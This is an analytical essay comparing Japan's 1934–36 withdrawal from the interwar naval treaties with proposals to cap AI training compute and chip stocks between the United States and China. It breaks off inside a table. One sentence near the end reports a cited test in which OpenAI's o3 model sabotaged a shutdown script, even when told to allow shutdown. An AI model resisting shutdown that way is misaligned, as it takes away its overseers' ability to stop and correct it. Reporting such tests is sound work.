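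Until about 1934 the ratio held back Japan, which was close to its limits, while the United States was well below its own. Once Congress was willing to build beyond treaty strength, the ratio would have restricted the United States instead. Japan therefore gave notice of ending the treaties just as they were about to become more useful to it.

If the Washington Treaty had stayed in force, it might have delayed the American expansion without preventing it, so its value to Japan is hard to judge. Congress passed the act of July 1940 more out of fear of Germany than because of anything Japan had done, and an American government that expected to lose the British fleet would not have respected a tonnage limit for long. But the treaty's ordinary rules required two years' notice of withdrawal. If the United States had given notice in July 1940 and kept to the terms, the capital ship and carrier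 limits would have lasted until July 1942.

### The timing of the war

In November 1941 the chiefs of Japan's forces cited the coming decline as a reason to fight soon. Admiral Nagano, who had led the delegation out of the London conference in 1936 and was now chief of the Naval General Staff, told the Supreme Military Council on 4 November that Japan had a good chance in the opening campaign and against the American fleet if war began in early December. He admitted that Japan had "no sure way of bringing the enemy to his knees" and that he could not predict the outcome of a war lasting several years. Navy Minister Shimada had said three days earlier that shortages of materials and industrial capacity would begin to weaken the navy in the third year of war.

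General Sugiyama, the army chief of staff, argued against delay on 5 November. He said first that Japan could not keep pace with the United States in an arms race, especially in aircraft. He then cited the growing defences of the Philippines, closer military cooperation among Japan's enemies, and the danger that by spring Japan might have to fight the Soviet Union as well. The weather also favoured an early start. The naval balance was therefore one of several considerations, though his first two points both concerned American preparations.

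Willmott gives the Two-Ocean Navy Act a larger role. Japan's navy began an eighteen-month mobilisation in June 1940, and he argues that it could not stay mobilised into 1942. He assumes that the American expansion was the main factor in the navy's calculations and that by July 1941 Japan had to go to war at once or give up the chance. He concedes that he has never been able to find out what the navy expected to happen at the end of 1941. The dates also fit his argument a little awkwardly, because the larger of the two American acts passed in July 1940, after the mobilisation had begun.

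The problem became urgent in July 1941, when Japanese forces occupied southern Indochina and the United States responded with an embargo. From then on Japan was using up oil it could not replace. According to JACAR, an Imperial Conference on 6 September set the end of October as the target for completing war preparations, while negotiations continued. In a statement from the same period, also on ibiblio, the High Command said that stocks of oil and other war materials were shrinking day by day while American preparations were growing "at a fantastic tempo".

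Japan had moved into Indochina largely because of its war in China, which it could not win but would not abandon. Ending that war would have removed much of the American reason for the embargo. Japan's navy would still have been on course to fall to 30 percent of American strength, but Japan would have had oil and no immediate reason to attack.

The months before the embargo suggest that the decline in Japan's relative naval strength would not have been enough on its own to lead it to war. Congress had passed the Two-Ocean Navy Act openly, so the Japanese navy could work out what it meant. Yet ibiblio's *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy from Political* records that in March 1941 the Naval General Staff had completed only an extremely rough study of a total war against the United States and Britain. Japan still hoped to get oil from the Dutch East Indies peacefully.

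## Whether a concession could have saved the treaties

The Treaty faction had warned that Japan would lose an open building race, and by 1941 the figures confirmed this. A better offer from Britain and the United States might have helped the faction win the argument in Tokyo while its members still held office. Whether it would have depends on why the treaties ended, which historians disagree about, partly because they have used different records.

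Hall used British and American government papers, so most of what he knows about Tokyo comes from foreign ambassadors and attachés. Asada used Japanese naval records that earlier historians had not seen and concentrates on the struggle inside the navy. Roger Dingman, in the U.S. Naval Institute's account, places Stephen Pelz's *Race to Pearl Harbor* (1974) among the works that drew on newly opened archives. Pelz saw the failed conference of 1935–36 as the start of a race that ended in war. A seven-volume study by Japanese historians from 1962–63 implied that Japan had prospered under the limits and might have avoided war if its politicians had stood up to the admirals.

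### Status and the timing of the revolt

The political scientist Steven Ward argues in *Status and the Challenge of Rising Powers* (2017) that refusals by the established powers can push a rising country into rejecting the whole international order. Wohlforth, Bajpai and colleagues (2019), in *H-Diplo ISSF Round Table*, explain his central idea, "status immobility", as a conviction in the rising country that the others will never give it the standing it deserves. Each refusal helps hardliners, who can say that moderation has earned nothing. Moderates then lose office or adopt the hardliners' position. If this happened in Japan, a timely concession could have kept it in the treaties.

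Rohan Mukherjee's *Japan and the Washington System in the Interwar Period* (2022) also starts from status but puts more weight on whether an institution is open to newcomers and treats them fairly.

Neither argument fits the dates well. Oh (2025), in *Japan's Status-Driven Restraint Despite Racial Humiliation, 1921–1936*, points out that Japan suffered two public insults well before it turned against the ratios. In 1919 the other powers kept a clause on racial equality out of the League of Nations Covenant, and in 1924 the US Congress ended Japanese immigration. Yet Japan accepted an unequal ratio in 1922 and further unequal limits in 1930. A navy committee reported in 1928 that the majority view in naval circles was that the Washington system had benefited Japan.

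Oh concludes that concern for status encouraged restraint in the 1920s, when Japan's leaders thought a great power earned respect by cooperating. Armaments fell from 47.8 percent of government spending in 1920 to 28.4 percent in 1930. In his account, this consensus broke down only after the depression of 1930–31 discredited the politicians who upheld it and their policies as a whole.

In November 1934 Norman Davis told Ambassador Matsudaira that Japanese hostility to the ratio was due to a misunderstanding. Matsudaira replied that the real cause was resentment of the 1924 immigration law. Roosevelt dismissed this as a "smoke screen". His view had some basis, since Matsudaira himself had negotiated the cruiser compromise of 1930, six years after the law. But the resentment could have become more important by 1934 if Japan's reasons for tolerating the grievance had disappeared.

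Oh relies heavily on Asada's research, and the consensus he describes was never complete. By February 1923 a revised defence policy had already dropped Kato Tomosaburo's principle of avoiding war with the United States. Kanti Bajpai, a reviewer in Wohlforth and colleagues, counted fewer than twenty primary sources across all of Ward's cases. He also notes that Ward cannot say how much weight to give status relative to security. The two are very hard to separate in the Japanese case, because the battleships that would have demonstrated equality would also have been useful in a war.

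Japan's moderates had already lost most of their influence by October 1934, so the refusal of parity cannot explain most of that loss. The status argument is more convincing for the earlier refusals of a 70 percent ratio, in 1921 and 1930.

### A navy that had already decided

In June 1934, according to Hall, every officer ranked captain or above signed a petition to the navy minister and the chief of the Naval General Staff. They asked for an end to the Washington Treaty and for a cabinet with the "whole-hearted confidence of the entire nation". They said they feared that younger officers might otherwise act more hastily. Osumi had been forcing out senior officers who supported the limits, so the petition is poor evidence of what every captain privately thought. But it makes it hard to believe that a British or American offer that autumn would have had organised support within the navy.

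The navy had also scheduled many ships in its 1931 and 1934 programmes for completion in 1937, just after the limits were due to lapse. This is weaker evidence of a decision to leave, because the London Treaty was going to expire at the end of 1936 anyway.

Officers' wishes do not explain why the government carried them out, which is the central question of *Institutional Dynamics, Civil-Military Relations and Japan’s 1936 Withdrawal from the Washington System* (Fatton 2017). The murder of Prime Minister Inukai in May 1932 is part of the answer. Asada, as Oh quotes him, found that Vice Admiral Takahashi argued for giving the General Staff more power over the Navy Ministry in order to placate angry young officers. Asada also thinks that the memory of the murder kept civilian leaders from acting in 1934.

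In *Japan's Quest for Autonomy* (1966), James Crowley objected to accounts that blame Japan's course in the 1930s on fanatics and conspirators. He argued that responsible officials made the main decisions through normal procedures, in pursuit of what they regarded as national security. For 1934, his view conflicts less with Asada's than it first appears to, because the Fleet faction and its allies held many of the responsible posts by then.

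It is harder to show that the navy wanted its demand to fail. In the summer of 1934 Captain Shimomura, the General Staff's envoy, told the American naval attaché that Japan might be satisfied with its existing total tonnage, with some adjustments, if the other powers conceded its right to build what it thought necessary. He was trying to persuade the Americans, so he may have made the terms sound easier than they were. Still, the navy had little reason to send him if it only wanted a refusal.

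### China and American strength

Hall concludes that governments agreed on naval limits in 1922 and 1930 because they had no serious conflicts with each other and faced no immediate threat from outside. Neither condition held in 1934. Emily Goldman's *Sunken Treaties* (1993) similarly attributes the success of the 1922 limits to the political settlement that accompanied them.

A comparable settlement in 1934 would have required major concessions from the United States. Oh reports that Japan proposed to Hull that year that it recognise the American position in the eastern Pacific in return for American recognition of its own position in the western Pacific. The United States would have had to accept Japan's conquest of Manchuria and probably whatever Japan did next in China.

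China does more to explain why Britain and the United States refused equal ceilings than why Japan demanded them. Japan stayed in the treaties for three years after invading Manchuria. In December 1932, more than a year into the occupation, it was still proposing ratios at the disarmament conference in Geneva.

Historians also blame American policy, but for opposite reasons. *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition* (Maurer and Maurer, 2023) argues that apparent American weakness encouraged Japan's navy to break out of the treaties. It holds that arms control works when rivals fear American power, and it uses the case to argue for building up American nuclear forces today. Dingman instead stresses how quickly Roosevelt started to build up the navy. The Vinson-Trammell Act authorized more than a hundred ships and more than a thousand aircraft over eight years, so Roosevelt had less need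 of a treaty.

The events of 1930 count against a simple version of the Maurers' argument. The United States was building very little under Hoover, yet Hamaguchi's government still feared a naval race and signed the London Treaty. American weakness helped the Fleet faction's case, but who governed in Tokyo mattered more. The American building that began in 1933 also did not make the Japanese navy more cautious, at least not in time to affect its demand.

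Dingman adds an economic reason. Saving money had been one of the best arguments for the treaties in all three capitals. In the 1920s governments believed that cutting military spending would make their countries richer, but by the mid-1930s deficit spending, even on warships, seemed to revive an economy, and it did so quickly in Japan.

### Seventy percent

Giving Japan 70 percent of American tonnage in every class would have been a fairly small concession. Raising its limits in the three classes where they were below 70 percent (capital ships, carriers and heavy cruisers) would have added 83,600 tons, about a fifth of what Japan needed for parity with the United States. The dispute in 1930 was smaller still. Japan was 17,600 tons short of 70 percent in heavy cruisers, less than two ships, and wanted to keep another 25,300 tons of submarines.

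The best time to offer Japan 70 percent was 1921 or 1930. According to the Japan Society's review of Asada's *From Mahan to Pearl Harbor*, the failure to get 70 percent at Washington alienated a large section of naval opinion. Hamaguchi's cabinet asked for 70 percent in 1930 and would gladly have accepted it. Kato Kanji would still have believed in parity, but he would have had much less reason to accuse the government of overriding the General Staff.

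British and American leaders would have found a concession harder to accept. American naval officers told the Senate in 1930 that even the treaty as signed would weaken their navy against Japan. But the 60 percent figure had no precise strategic basis. Arthur Balfour, who led the British delegation in 1921, described the ratio as "a practical principle of easy application" and not a calculation of what each navy needed.

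Hall calls the 5:3 ratio a "disastrous mistake" because it offended Japan and isolated the Japanese leaders who supported it. But he also complains that the ratio and the freeze on bases together left Japan too strong in the western Pacific. A 70 percent ratio would have offended Japan less but made it even stronger there.

By 1934 a concession on the ratios would have come too late. Japan's Geneva proposals of December 1932 included ratios of 11:8 in battleships and 12:10 in heavy cruisers, or 73 and 83 percent, with equality in the other classes. Within a year Kato Kanji was writing in the Japanese press that every independent nation had a right to equality, and by November 1934 Japan's delegates had ruled out even 5-4-4. The British were no more flexible. Admiral Little, the deputy chief of the British naval staff, had told Davis that April that the Royal Navy opposed any increase for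 Japan, which in his view already had parity for defensive purposes.

### Equal status with declared programmes

Japan refused the binding programme in the British middle course, so recognising its equality in words was not enough. Its objection may have concerned status as well as ships, because a contract to remain smaller was itself humiliating. Matsudaira had said on 24 October that an agreement to stay below the common ceiling would be "a disguised continuance of the ratio system".

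A voluntary declaration had a better chance. Matsudaira never clearly ruled it out, and Shimomura's hint about existing tonnage was compatible with it. In London, Simon and Chamberlain wanted such a deal, although the Admiralty opposed letting Japan catch up after 1942. In Tokyo, the General Staff and Osumi would have had to agree to publish figures and then keep to them. Roosevelt and Hull would have had to reveal an American programme, which they refused to do, and defend the arrangement to a Congress suspicious of concessions.

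Even then, the declarations might not have been accurate. Hall writes that Japan declared its *Nachi* and *Atago* classes of heavy cruiser at 10,000 tons per ship, but that the ships reportedly displaced some 3,000 tons more. Across the eight ships in the two classes, the undeclared tonnage would be about 24,000 tons, far more than the 600 tons by which Japan was officially under its limits at the end of 1933.

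The tentative schedule of December 1934 gave Japan two new capital ships for 1937–42, and Japan's 1937 programme contained two, *Yamato* and *Musashi*, each nearly twice the old maximum size. Japan could therefore have laid down exactly the number of battleships it had declared and still badly misled the other governments, unless the declaration also covered tonnage and someone could check it. The 1937 programme also contained two large carriers, while the schedule had none.

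### Parity at a high ceiling

Equal ceilings at the existing American level would probably have satisfied Japan's navy, at least for a time, because they would have met its main demand without requiring it to scrap anything. But the British cabinet, the Admiralty, nearly all the Dominions, Roosevelt, the State Department and the US Navy would have had to change their minds, and two-thirds of the Senate would then have had to approve the treaty. There is no sign that any of them was close to agreeing.

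The most encouraging precedent is Britain's acceptance of naval parity with the United States. Hall argues that the treaties let Britain give up its supremacy gracefully and keep the American goodwill it would need in a major war. Ward's one peaceful case is Britain's earlier accommodation of the United States, in the 1890s. But Britain did not expect to fight the Americans, and the two countries had no dispute comparable to the one with Japan over China. Parity for Japan would also have given its militarists the diplomatic victory that Davis feared.

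A high common ceiling would eventually have restrained the United States, though it might not have restrained Japan much. If the American treaty allowance had been the ceiling for both countries, Japan's actual fleet at the end of 1941 would have been roughly 200,000 tons below it and the actual American fleet roughly 200,000 tons above. The treaty would therefore have protected Japan from American industry better than the Fleet faction realised, at least until the fall of France.

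### Promises and shifting power

James Fearon, an American political scientist, published the best-known theory of this kind of bargaining failure in 1995. A simplified version has two states that divide something worth 1 each year. The declining state can secure a share p now, but only a smaller share p′ in each of n later years, because its rival is growing stronger. It can instead force the issue now, by war for example, and keep p permanently at a cost c. The most its rival can offer to prevent this is the whole of this year's prize. Forcing the issue is then worth it when

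n(p − p′) > (1 − p) + c.

The left side of the inequality is the declining state's future loss, and the right side is the extra it could get this year by waiting, plus the cost of acting. If p is 0.6, p′ is 0.4 and c is 0.5, five later years are enough to make acting now better than waiting. Both states could do better if the rising one promised never to use its new strength, but nothing would make it keep the promise.

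Headroom creates a similar problem, because the concession itself allows the balance to shift. Let S be the treaty's value to the leading state if its rival leaves the headroom unused, U its value if the rival builds up to the ceiling, and R the value of having no treaty. If π is the probability that the rival builds, the leader should accept only if

π < (S − R)/(S − U).

Invented numbers can illustrate why London was more willing than Washington to explore such a deal. Suppose both governments put S at 100 and U at 40. The Americans expected to win a race, so they might put R at 90 and accept the deal only if the chance of Japan building up was below one in six. The British could not afford a race. If they put R at 50, they could accept any chance below five in six. Because the British had more to lose without a treaty, they could favor the deal even if they trusted Matsudaira no more than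 the Americans did.

A trailing state that accepts a freeze has to trust the leader to revise it later. Under the "sloping line" offer, Japan would have had to wait until after 1942 while Britain rearmed, and a better-armed Britain would have had less reason to honor the deal. Britain also could not make promises for the United States. Japan had accepted limits in 1930 that were open to revision in 1935, and the Americans then offered the same ratio with smaller fleets.

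The theory fits the Japanese decision of 1934 less well. A country that expects to fall behind should want limits that bind its stronger rival, as Kato Tomosaburo had argued. The Fleet faction gave up the limits largely because it doubted that the Americans would build, and a more trustworthy promise would not have corrected that mistake. The theory also treats each country as a single decision-maker, but Matsudaira could not commit his own navy, so his assurance was doubtful even before any shift in power.

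By 1941 Japan was clearly the declining side. Maurer and Maurer describe its attack as an attempt to use a "window of opportunity" before the new American fleet arrived, which is close to what the first inequality predicts. Even here the fit is imperfect, because the oil embargo would have weakened Japan even if the Americans had built no more ships.

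## Freezes, ratios and equal ceilings in proposals to limit AI compute

Most published proposals for an international limit on AI would cap the size of a single training run, the computation that produces a new model, at the same level for every country. Such a cap would not settle how much computing power the United States and China could each have in total, and a dispute over that kind of question ended the naval treaties.

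### Why compute

AI compute comes mainly from specialised chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centres. Developers use the chips to train models and then to run the finished ones, which is called inference. They measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations the chips perform.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, proposed treating advanced AI chips like enriched uranium, mainly to keep them from rogue actors. They cited a correlation of more than 95 percent between the compute used to train a model and its scores on standard tests. That figure may overstate the effect of compute alone, because newer models usually also have better algorithms. They argued more convincingly that governments can count and withhold chips but not ideas.

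The most detailed plan for doing so is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025. They want to stop the development of AI far more capable than people until someone can show that it is safe. They think monitoring chip production is feasible, despite China's emerging supply chain, because TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors for AI chips and ASML in the Netherlands makes all the machines that print the finest patterns on them. Data centres with 100,000 chips are hard to hide, and intelligence services could probably find those with 10,000, but the search becomes difficult below 100 chips.

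A fixed cap on compute would weaken with time because algorithms improve. Scher and his colleagues cite an estimate by Anson Ho and others that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If C is the cap, then after t years a run at the cap is worth

C × 3ᵗ

in terms of the original methods. After five years the factor is 243. For the same reason, inspectors who could safely ignore a group of 16 chips in the first year would have to worry about a single chip by the fourth. The draft agreement therefore restricts research into better training methods and better chips as well as compute. Its authors expect this to be controversial, and it would be harder to verify than a chip count.

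### One run or the whole stock

The time a training run takes depends on the number of chips. If N chips each have a top speed s, and the run uses a fraction u of that speed, a run of C operations takes

T = C / (N × s × u).

Scher and his colleagues calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, working at half their top speed, would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, the largest run they would allow. By the same arithmetic, 1,000 chips would need about 12 days, and 100,000 would need less than three hours. A country with 100,000 chips could complete roughly 3,000 maximum-size runs in a year, and a country with a million chips could complete ten times as many.

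A cap on the size of training runs is therefore a qualitative limit, like the 35,000-ton limit on a battleship. It would stop both countries from building the largest models, but the country with more chips could still train more of the permitted models and run more copies of them. Only a limit on each country's total stock of chips would be quantitative in the sense of the naval treaties and require governments to choose between a freeze, a ratio and an equal ceiling.

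The table shows what each would mean if the United States had 80 units of compute and China had 10. The numbers are invented.

| Limit on the national stock | United States | China | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze at existing levels | 80 | 10 | Neither may grow |
| 5:3 ratio, American total unchanged | 80 | 48 | China may add 38 |
| Equal ceiling at the American level | 80 | 80 | China may add 70 |
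| Equal ceiling at the Chinese level | 10 | 10 | United States gives up 70 |

A freeze would also set a ratio, in this case 8:1, though the treaty would not need to state it. With a gap that wide, even the 5:3 ratio that Japan resented would let China increase its compute almost fivefold.

### What the proposals specify

Andrea Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, made an early proposal for an equal training cap in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). His draft treaty would ban the development of any AI system above an agreed compute threshold. It would also commit its members to plan for emergencies, protect whistleblowers, avoid an AI arms race and negotiate an international agency for enforcement.

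The draft agreement of 2025 would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need no permission. The ceiling is low, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train and between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the ceiling by mid-2025. People could keep using those models but could not use more than 10²³ operations to train them further.

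The agreement sets no limit on how many chips a country may have. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared, monitored facility. Each country would register these chips within 120 days and update the register at least every 90 days. The two governments would learn each other's totals without having agreed on what those totals should be. Any later limit on stocks would require this information.

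One article comes closer to a quantitative limit by allowing the agreement's Executive Council, which would at first consist only of the United States and China, to cap the world's yearly production of AI chips. This is meant to stop a country from building up enough manufacturing capacity to leave the agreement and quickly develop dangerous AI. A limit on production would in time limit the stock too. If chips last L years and a country receives P a year, its stock settles at P × L. But the article does not divide production between countries, so the two governments would face the question of shares the first time they set a limit.

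The trade rules could also favour one side. Members could normally sell each other AI chips, but selling chipmaking equipment would need the agreement of both council members. The ban on research into better chip manufacturing would apply to everyone. China would have the same training cap and veto as the United States, but Washington could stop it from importing the machines it needs to catch up in chipmaking. Equal rules for AI models might therefore preserve China's disadvantage in chipmaking. Scher and his colleagues accept, however, that the United States would lose its technological lead in AI under their plan.

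Their exit terms are far stricter than those of the Washington Treaty. A country could leave only if extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk, and it would have to give 12 months' notice. During that time it would have to hand over or disable its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chip-making equipment. Even after leaving, it could face sabotage or military strikes if it tried to build superintelligence. When Japan gave notice in 1934, it did not have to give a reason, and it kept its whole fleet. It is hard to imagine the United States or China accepting these terms unless they were already very frightened of AI, as the authors assume they would be.

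Finke also assumes an equal cap on training compute, but wants an easier exit. His agreement, between China and the members of NATO, would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. If the members could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A member could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice.

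Finke derives the four-month notice period from construction times. If a country outside the agreement acquired enough chips for a run at the limit and started building a data centre for them, he reasons, the members would want to be free of the agreement before the data centre was finished. The fastest large data centre so far took about four months to build, though the fastest planned time for a one-gigawatt data centre is 12 months. Finke's notice period is short compared with those of other treaties, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in one comparison.

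He recognises that a fixed term has a drawback, because developers who expect the agreement to lapse can use its last years to prepare. Japan's navy prepared in a similar way by scheduling ships for completion in 1937.

Both plans restrict the leader as well as the follower. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes a fictional case in which the limits would fall almost entirely on one country. The United States has about 80 percent of the world's AI chips, and an American company has built a system that can do nearly all remote work. China fears that the Americans will use it to develop far more powerful AI, and threatens war. The two governments then agree to slow American development and let China verify it. In return for accepting its weaker position, China might get access to the previous generation of models or a share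 of the economic gains. The naval powers never seriously considered giving the weaker side some of the benefits of the stronger side's position instead of the right to match it.

Export policy can set a ratio without a treaty. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* contrasts the Biden administration's controls, which were meant to maximize the American advantage in compute, with a policy of keeping that advantage fixed. Under the second policy, the United States would sell China chips that match the performance of those China makes itself. The number sold also matters, since Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million of Nvidia's H200 chips.

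Suppose the United States wants China's stock to be a fraction r of its own stock A, and China already has D from its own factories. The exports that would produce this ratio are

M = rA − D.

As D grows, M shrinks, and once D exceeds rA the United States has nothing left to withhold. The United States can impose a ratio of this kind without China's agreement, but the ratio lasts only as long as China depends on imports.

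### Who would gain from a cap

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue that China will not accept a deal to pace AI development that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to threaten to throttle China, presumably through US control of technology that China needs, to obtain a deal that restrains both countries. If they are right, China would reject a permanent freeze of chip stocks or a permanent ratio. It might accept a temporary freeze, and an equal training cap might suit it well.

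Chinese statements give some support to this reading, but they do not amount to a demand for parity in chips. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China's government declared that all countries, whatever their size or strength, should have equal rights to develop and use AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented an action plan for AI governance and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Countries could have equal rights to develop AI and still hold very different numbers of chips. But the principle would be hard to reconcile with a treaty that set a lower limit for China, and it is also an argument against American export controls.

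In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, Mark Beall recalls mentioning at a meeting in Beijing how long the United States and the Soviet Union had taken to build up nuclear coordination. His Chinese counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." The speaker is anonymous and may have been joking, but the reply suggests a worry that equal limits would not help China much either if the United States could use the period of restraint to win the wider contest.

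American opponents of a treaty have the reverse worry. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy, give two reasons why China would want limits. They expect China to cheat, while American courts would make American companies comply. They also think China is behind in the most capable models and the hardware to run them, so it would gain by slowing everyone else while it tried to speed up.

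The second reason depends on the type of limit. An equal training cap would take away much of the American lead in models, and an equal ceiling on chips would give China room to grow that the United States lacked. A freeze that both countries observed would do neither, because it would stop China from catching up. Dodge and Hochberg's objection to a freeze therefore depends almost entirely on whether China could cheat, which depends on verification.

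Dodge and Hochberg think verification is close to impossible, because the same model can write a legal brief or help attack a computer network, and inspectors would see no change in the equipment. This is a good objection to a treaty that tries to ban harmful uses of AI, but it applies less to a count of chips or a limit on the size of training runs. They argue that chips are not suitable for ceilings either, and point to smuggling. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and Reuters found at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking access to such chips through cloud services.

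Dodge and Hochberg propose instead that the United States and its allies deny China chips, chip-making tools, software and cloud access. Yet smugglers who can evade a treaty can also evade export controls, and enforcing either would require governments to know where the chips are. Export controls do not need China's consent, but a treaty would give inspectors access inside China if China honoured it. Dodge and Hochberg estimate that the West's advantage in these technologies will last five to ten years. They disclose in a note that an AI model largely wrote the section of their paper containing this estimate and the argument about inspection.

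In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) conclude instead that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. Their sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argues that governments can limit frontier AI in ways that can be verified, reported and independently audited.

A simple model shows what such an argument requires. Let V be the value to a country of restraint by both sides, and B the value of racing ahead while the other holds back. Racing also brings a probability d of a disaster that costs the racer D. If the other side is restrained, holding back is better when

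dD > B − V.

The left side of the inequality is the cheater's own expected loss from dangerous AI, and the right side is the reward for cheating. If both governments think that loss is large, each has a reason to keep the agreement even when it could get away with cheating. If either sees AI mainly as a source of power, as Dodge and Hochberg believe China does, it will want to cheat, and the agreement has to rely on detection and punishment.

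Dodge and Hochberg acknowledge the danger, citing a test in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. They still recommend going as fast as possible because they do not believe China would slow down.

### How writers on AI use the naval treaties

Scher and his colleagues cite the Washington Treaty as a precedent for two measures. The first is setting a limit below what countries already have, as the naval powers did when they agreed to scrap ships. The second is exchanging inventories, since the treaty listed each navy's capital ships and required notice when a navy replaced one. They caution that a precedent shows that governments can agree to a measure, not that it will work. They do not discuss how the treaty ended.

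Finke cites the Washington Treaty, but only as an example of exit terms, and he misdates the treaty. He would leave out the right to withdraw if no country outside the agreement could develop frontier AI, partly because of the treaty's "relative success". This is an odd conclusion, because the treaty allowed withdrawal and Japan used that provision.

The R Street Institute, which favours free markets and limited government, draws heavily on Japan's departure from the naval treaties. Its *AI Dialogue with China*, written a week before a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, argues that the United States should talk to China but sign nothing, because the other navies had planned around treaty limits that Japan no longer recognised. The argument has some force, since Britain kept to 14-inch guns in its new battleships after Japan had refused that limit. But the unrestricted race went badly for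 Japan, whose naval strength was falling relative to America's by 1941.

R Street's second example, the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, is better evidence for its case. The Soviet government signed the 1972 convention but kept developing the weapons, and the other members could not detect the cheating. R Street thinks AI is similarly hard to check because it has no equivalent of naval tonnage, and notes that the number of parameters in a model is a poor guide to its ability. The compute proposals instead count chips and operations, which are closer to tonnage, although better algorithms change how much ability a given number of operations can produce.

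None of these three works mentions that Japan asked for equal ceilings, or that Britain and the United States refused. R Street comes closest to the events of 1934–36 but treats Japan's exit as simple defection. Dodge and Hochberg do not mention the naval treaties and rely instead on Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and on Soviet arms control. Almost no published work, therefore, compares Japan's demand for a common upper limit with a possible Chinese demand for equal compute. Maurer and Maurer drew lessons from the naval race for dealing with China, but their subject was nuclear weapons.

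### Where the talks stand

The United States and China have one agreement that limits a use of AI. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) reports that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima in November 2024 that a human, not AI, must control the decision to use a nuclear weapon. The agreement does not restrict how much compute either country has or what models it trains.

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 with AI on the agenda. Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, was to lead the American side of the proposed dialogue and named weaponisation and runaway AI as the two main risks. R Street objected that a finance ministry should not set technical rules for AI safety. It made a similar complaint about the talks begun under Biden, to which China had sent diplomats without technical expertise.

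By September, fear of catastrophe had moved AI to the top of the agenda for the next meeting, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Lonergan (2026) notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that AI was also among the subjects of Xi's visit to the White House late that month. The two governments agreed to continue a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for handling incidents. R Street supports measures of this kind. They also resemble the first stages of the path that Scher and his colleagues sketch, which begins with declarations, information sharing and secure communications and limits training only in its third stage.

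Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-November at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Liu and Widder (2026) wrote in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* that the two leaders were expected to continue the AI dialogue there. There is no public sign that either government has proposed a cap on training runs or national chip stocks.

For now, the United States limits China's compute through export controls, and it has not decided what it wants from them. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, Rhodium Group describes a choice between bargaining with China over the controls and enforcing them strictly, and considers a middle path more likely than either.

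## How far the naval case applies to a compute cap

The United States leads China in AI compute by far more than the 1.67 to 1 ratio in warships that Japan resented. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research institute Epoch AI, uses customs and production records to estimate where new chips go. It estimates that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself, which is a ratio of about 7 to 1.

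### National totals adjusted for performance

Counting chips would understate the gap. 何 (2026) puts China's share of the world's chips at about 18 percent in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the same data. If both percentages are right, the average chip in China has about half the computing power of the average chip elsewhere.

Epoch AI corrects for this by converting every chip into H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia chip that was the most widely used in 2023 and 2024. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the comparison uses each chip's peak speed in 8-bit operations. If a country has nᵢ chips of type i, each with speed sᵢ, and an H100 has speed h, the country's total is

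E = Σ nᵢ × (sᵢ / h).

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) rates Huawei's Ascend 910C chip at about 0.76 and Nvidia's B200 and B300 at about 2.5. A treaty's choice of unit would therefore matter a great deal. If a treaty allowed each country the same number of chips, and the Americans used B300s while the Chinese used 910Cs, the United States would have more than three times as much compute as China, a worse ratio for China than 5:3 was for Japan.

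Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world's AI computing capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. Applying Epoch AI's country shares to that total gives about 12.3 million for the United States and 1.7 million for China. The totals have grown since then, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of a single chip family in the third quarter of 2026. The ratio between the countries is more useful here than the totals.

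The Chinese figure is less certain than the American one, partly because of smuggling. Federal Reserve (2026) staff treat data on China's computing clusters as a lower bound, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* stresses how widely estimates vary. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, and implies that China had legally bought or made about 1.2 million more. The Chinese total would then be 1.5 to 2.8 million, and the American lead roughly four to eight to one.

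### What five limits would do

The table uses the central estimates, in millions of H100-equivalents, and assumes that the American total stays where it is under a 5:3 ratio.

| Limit | United States | China | Effect on the United States | Effect on China | Combined total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 12.3 | 1.7 | Keeps all | Keeps all | 14.0 |
| 5:3 ratio | 12.3 | 7.4 | Keeps all | May add 5.7 | 19.7 |
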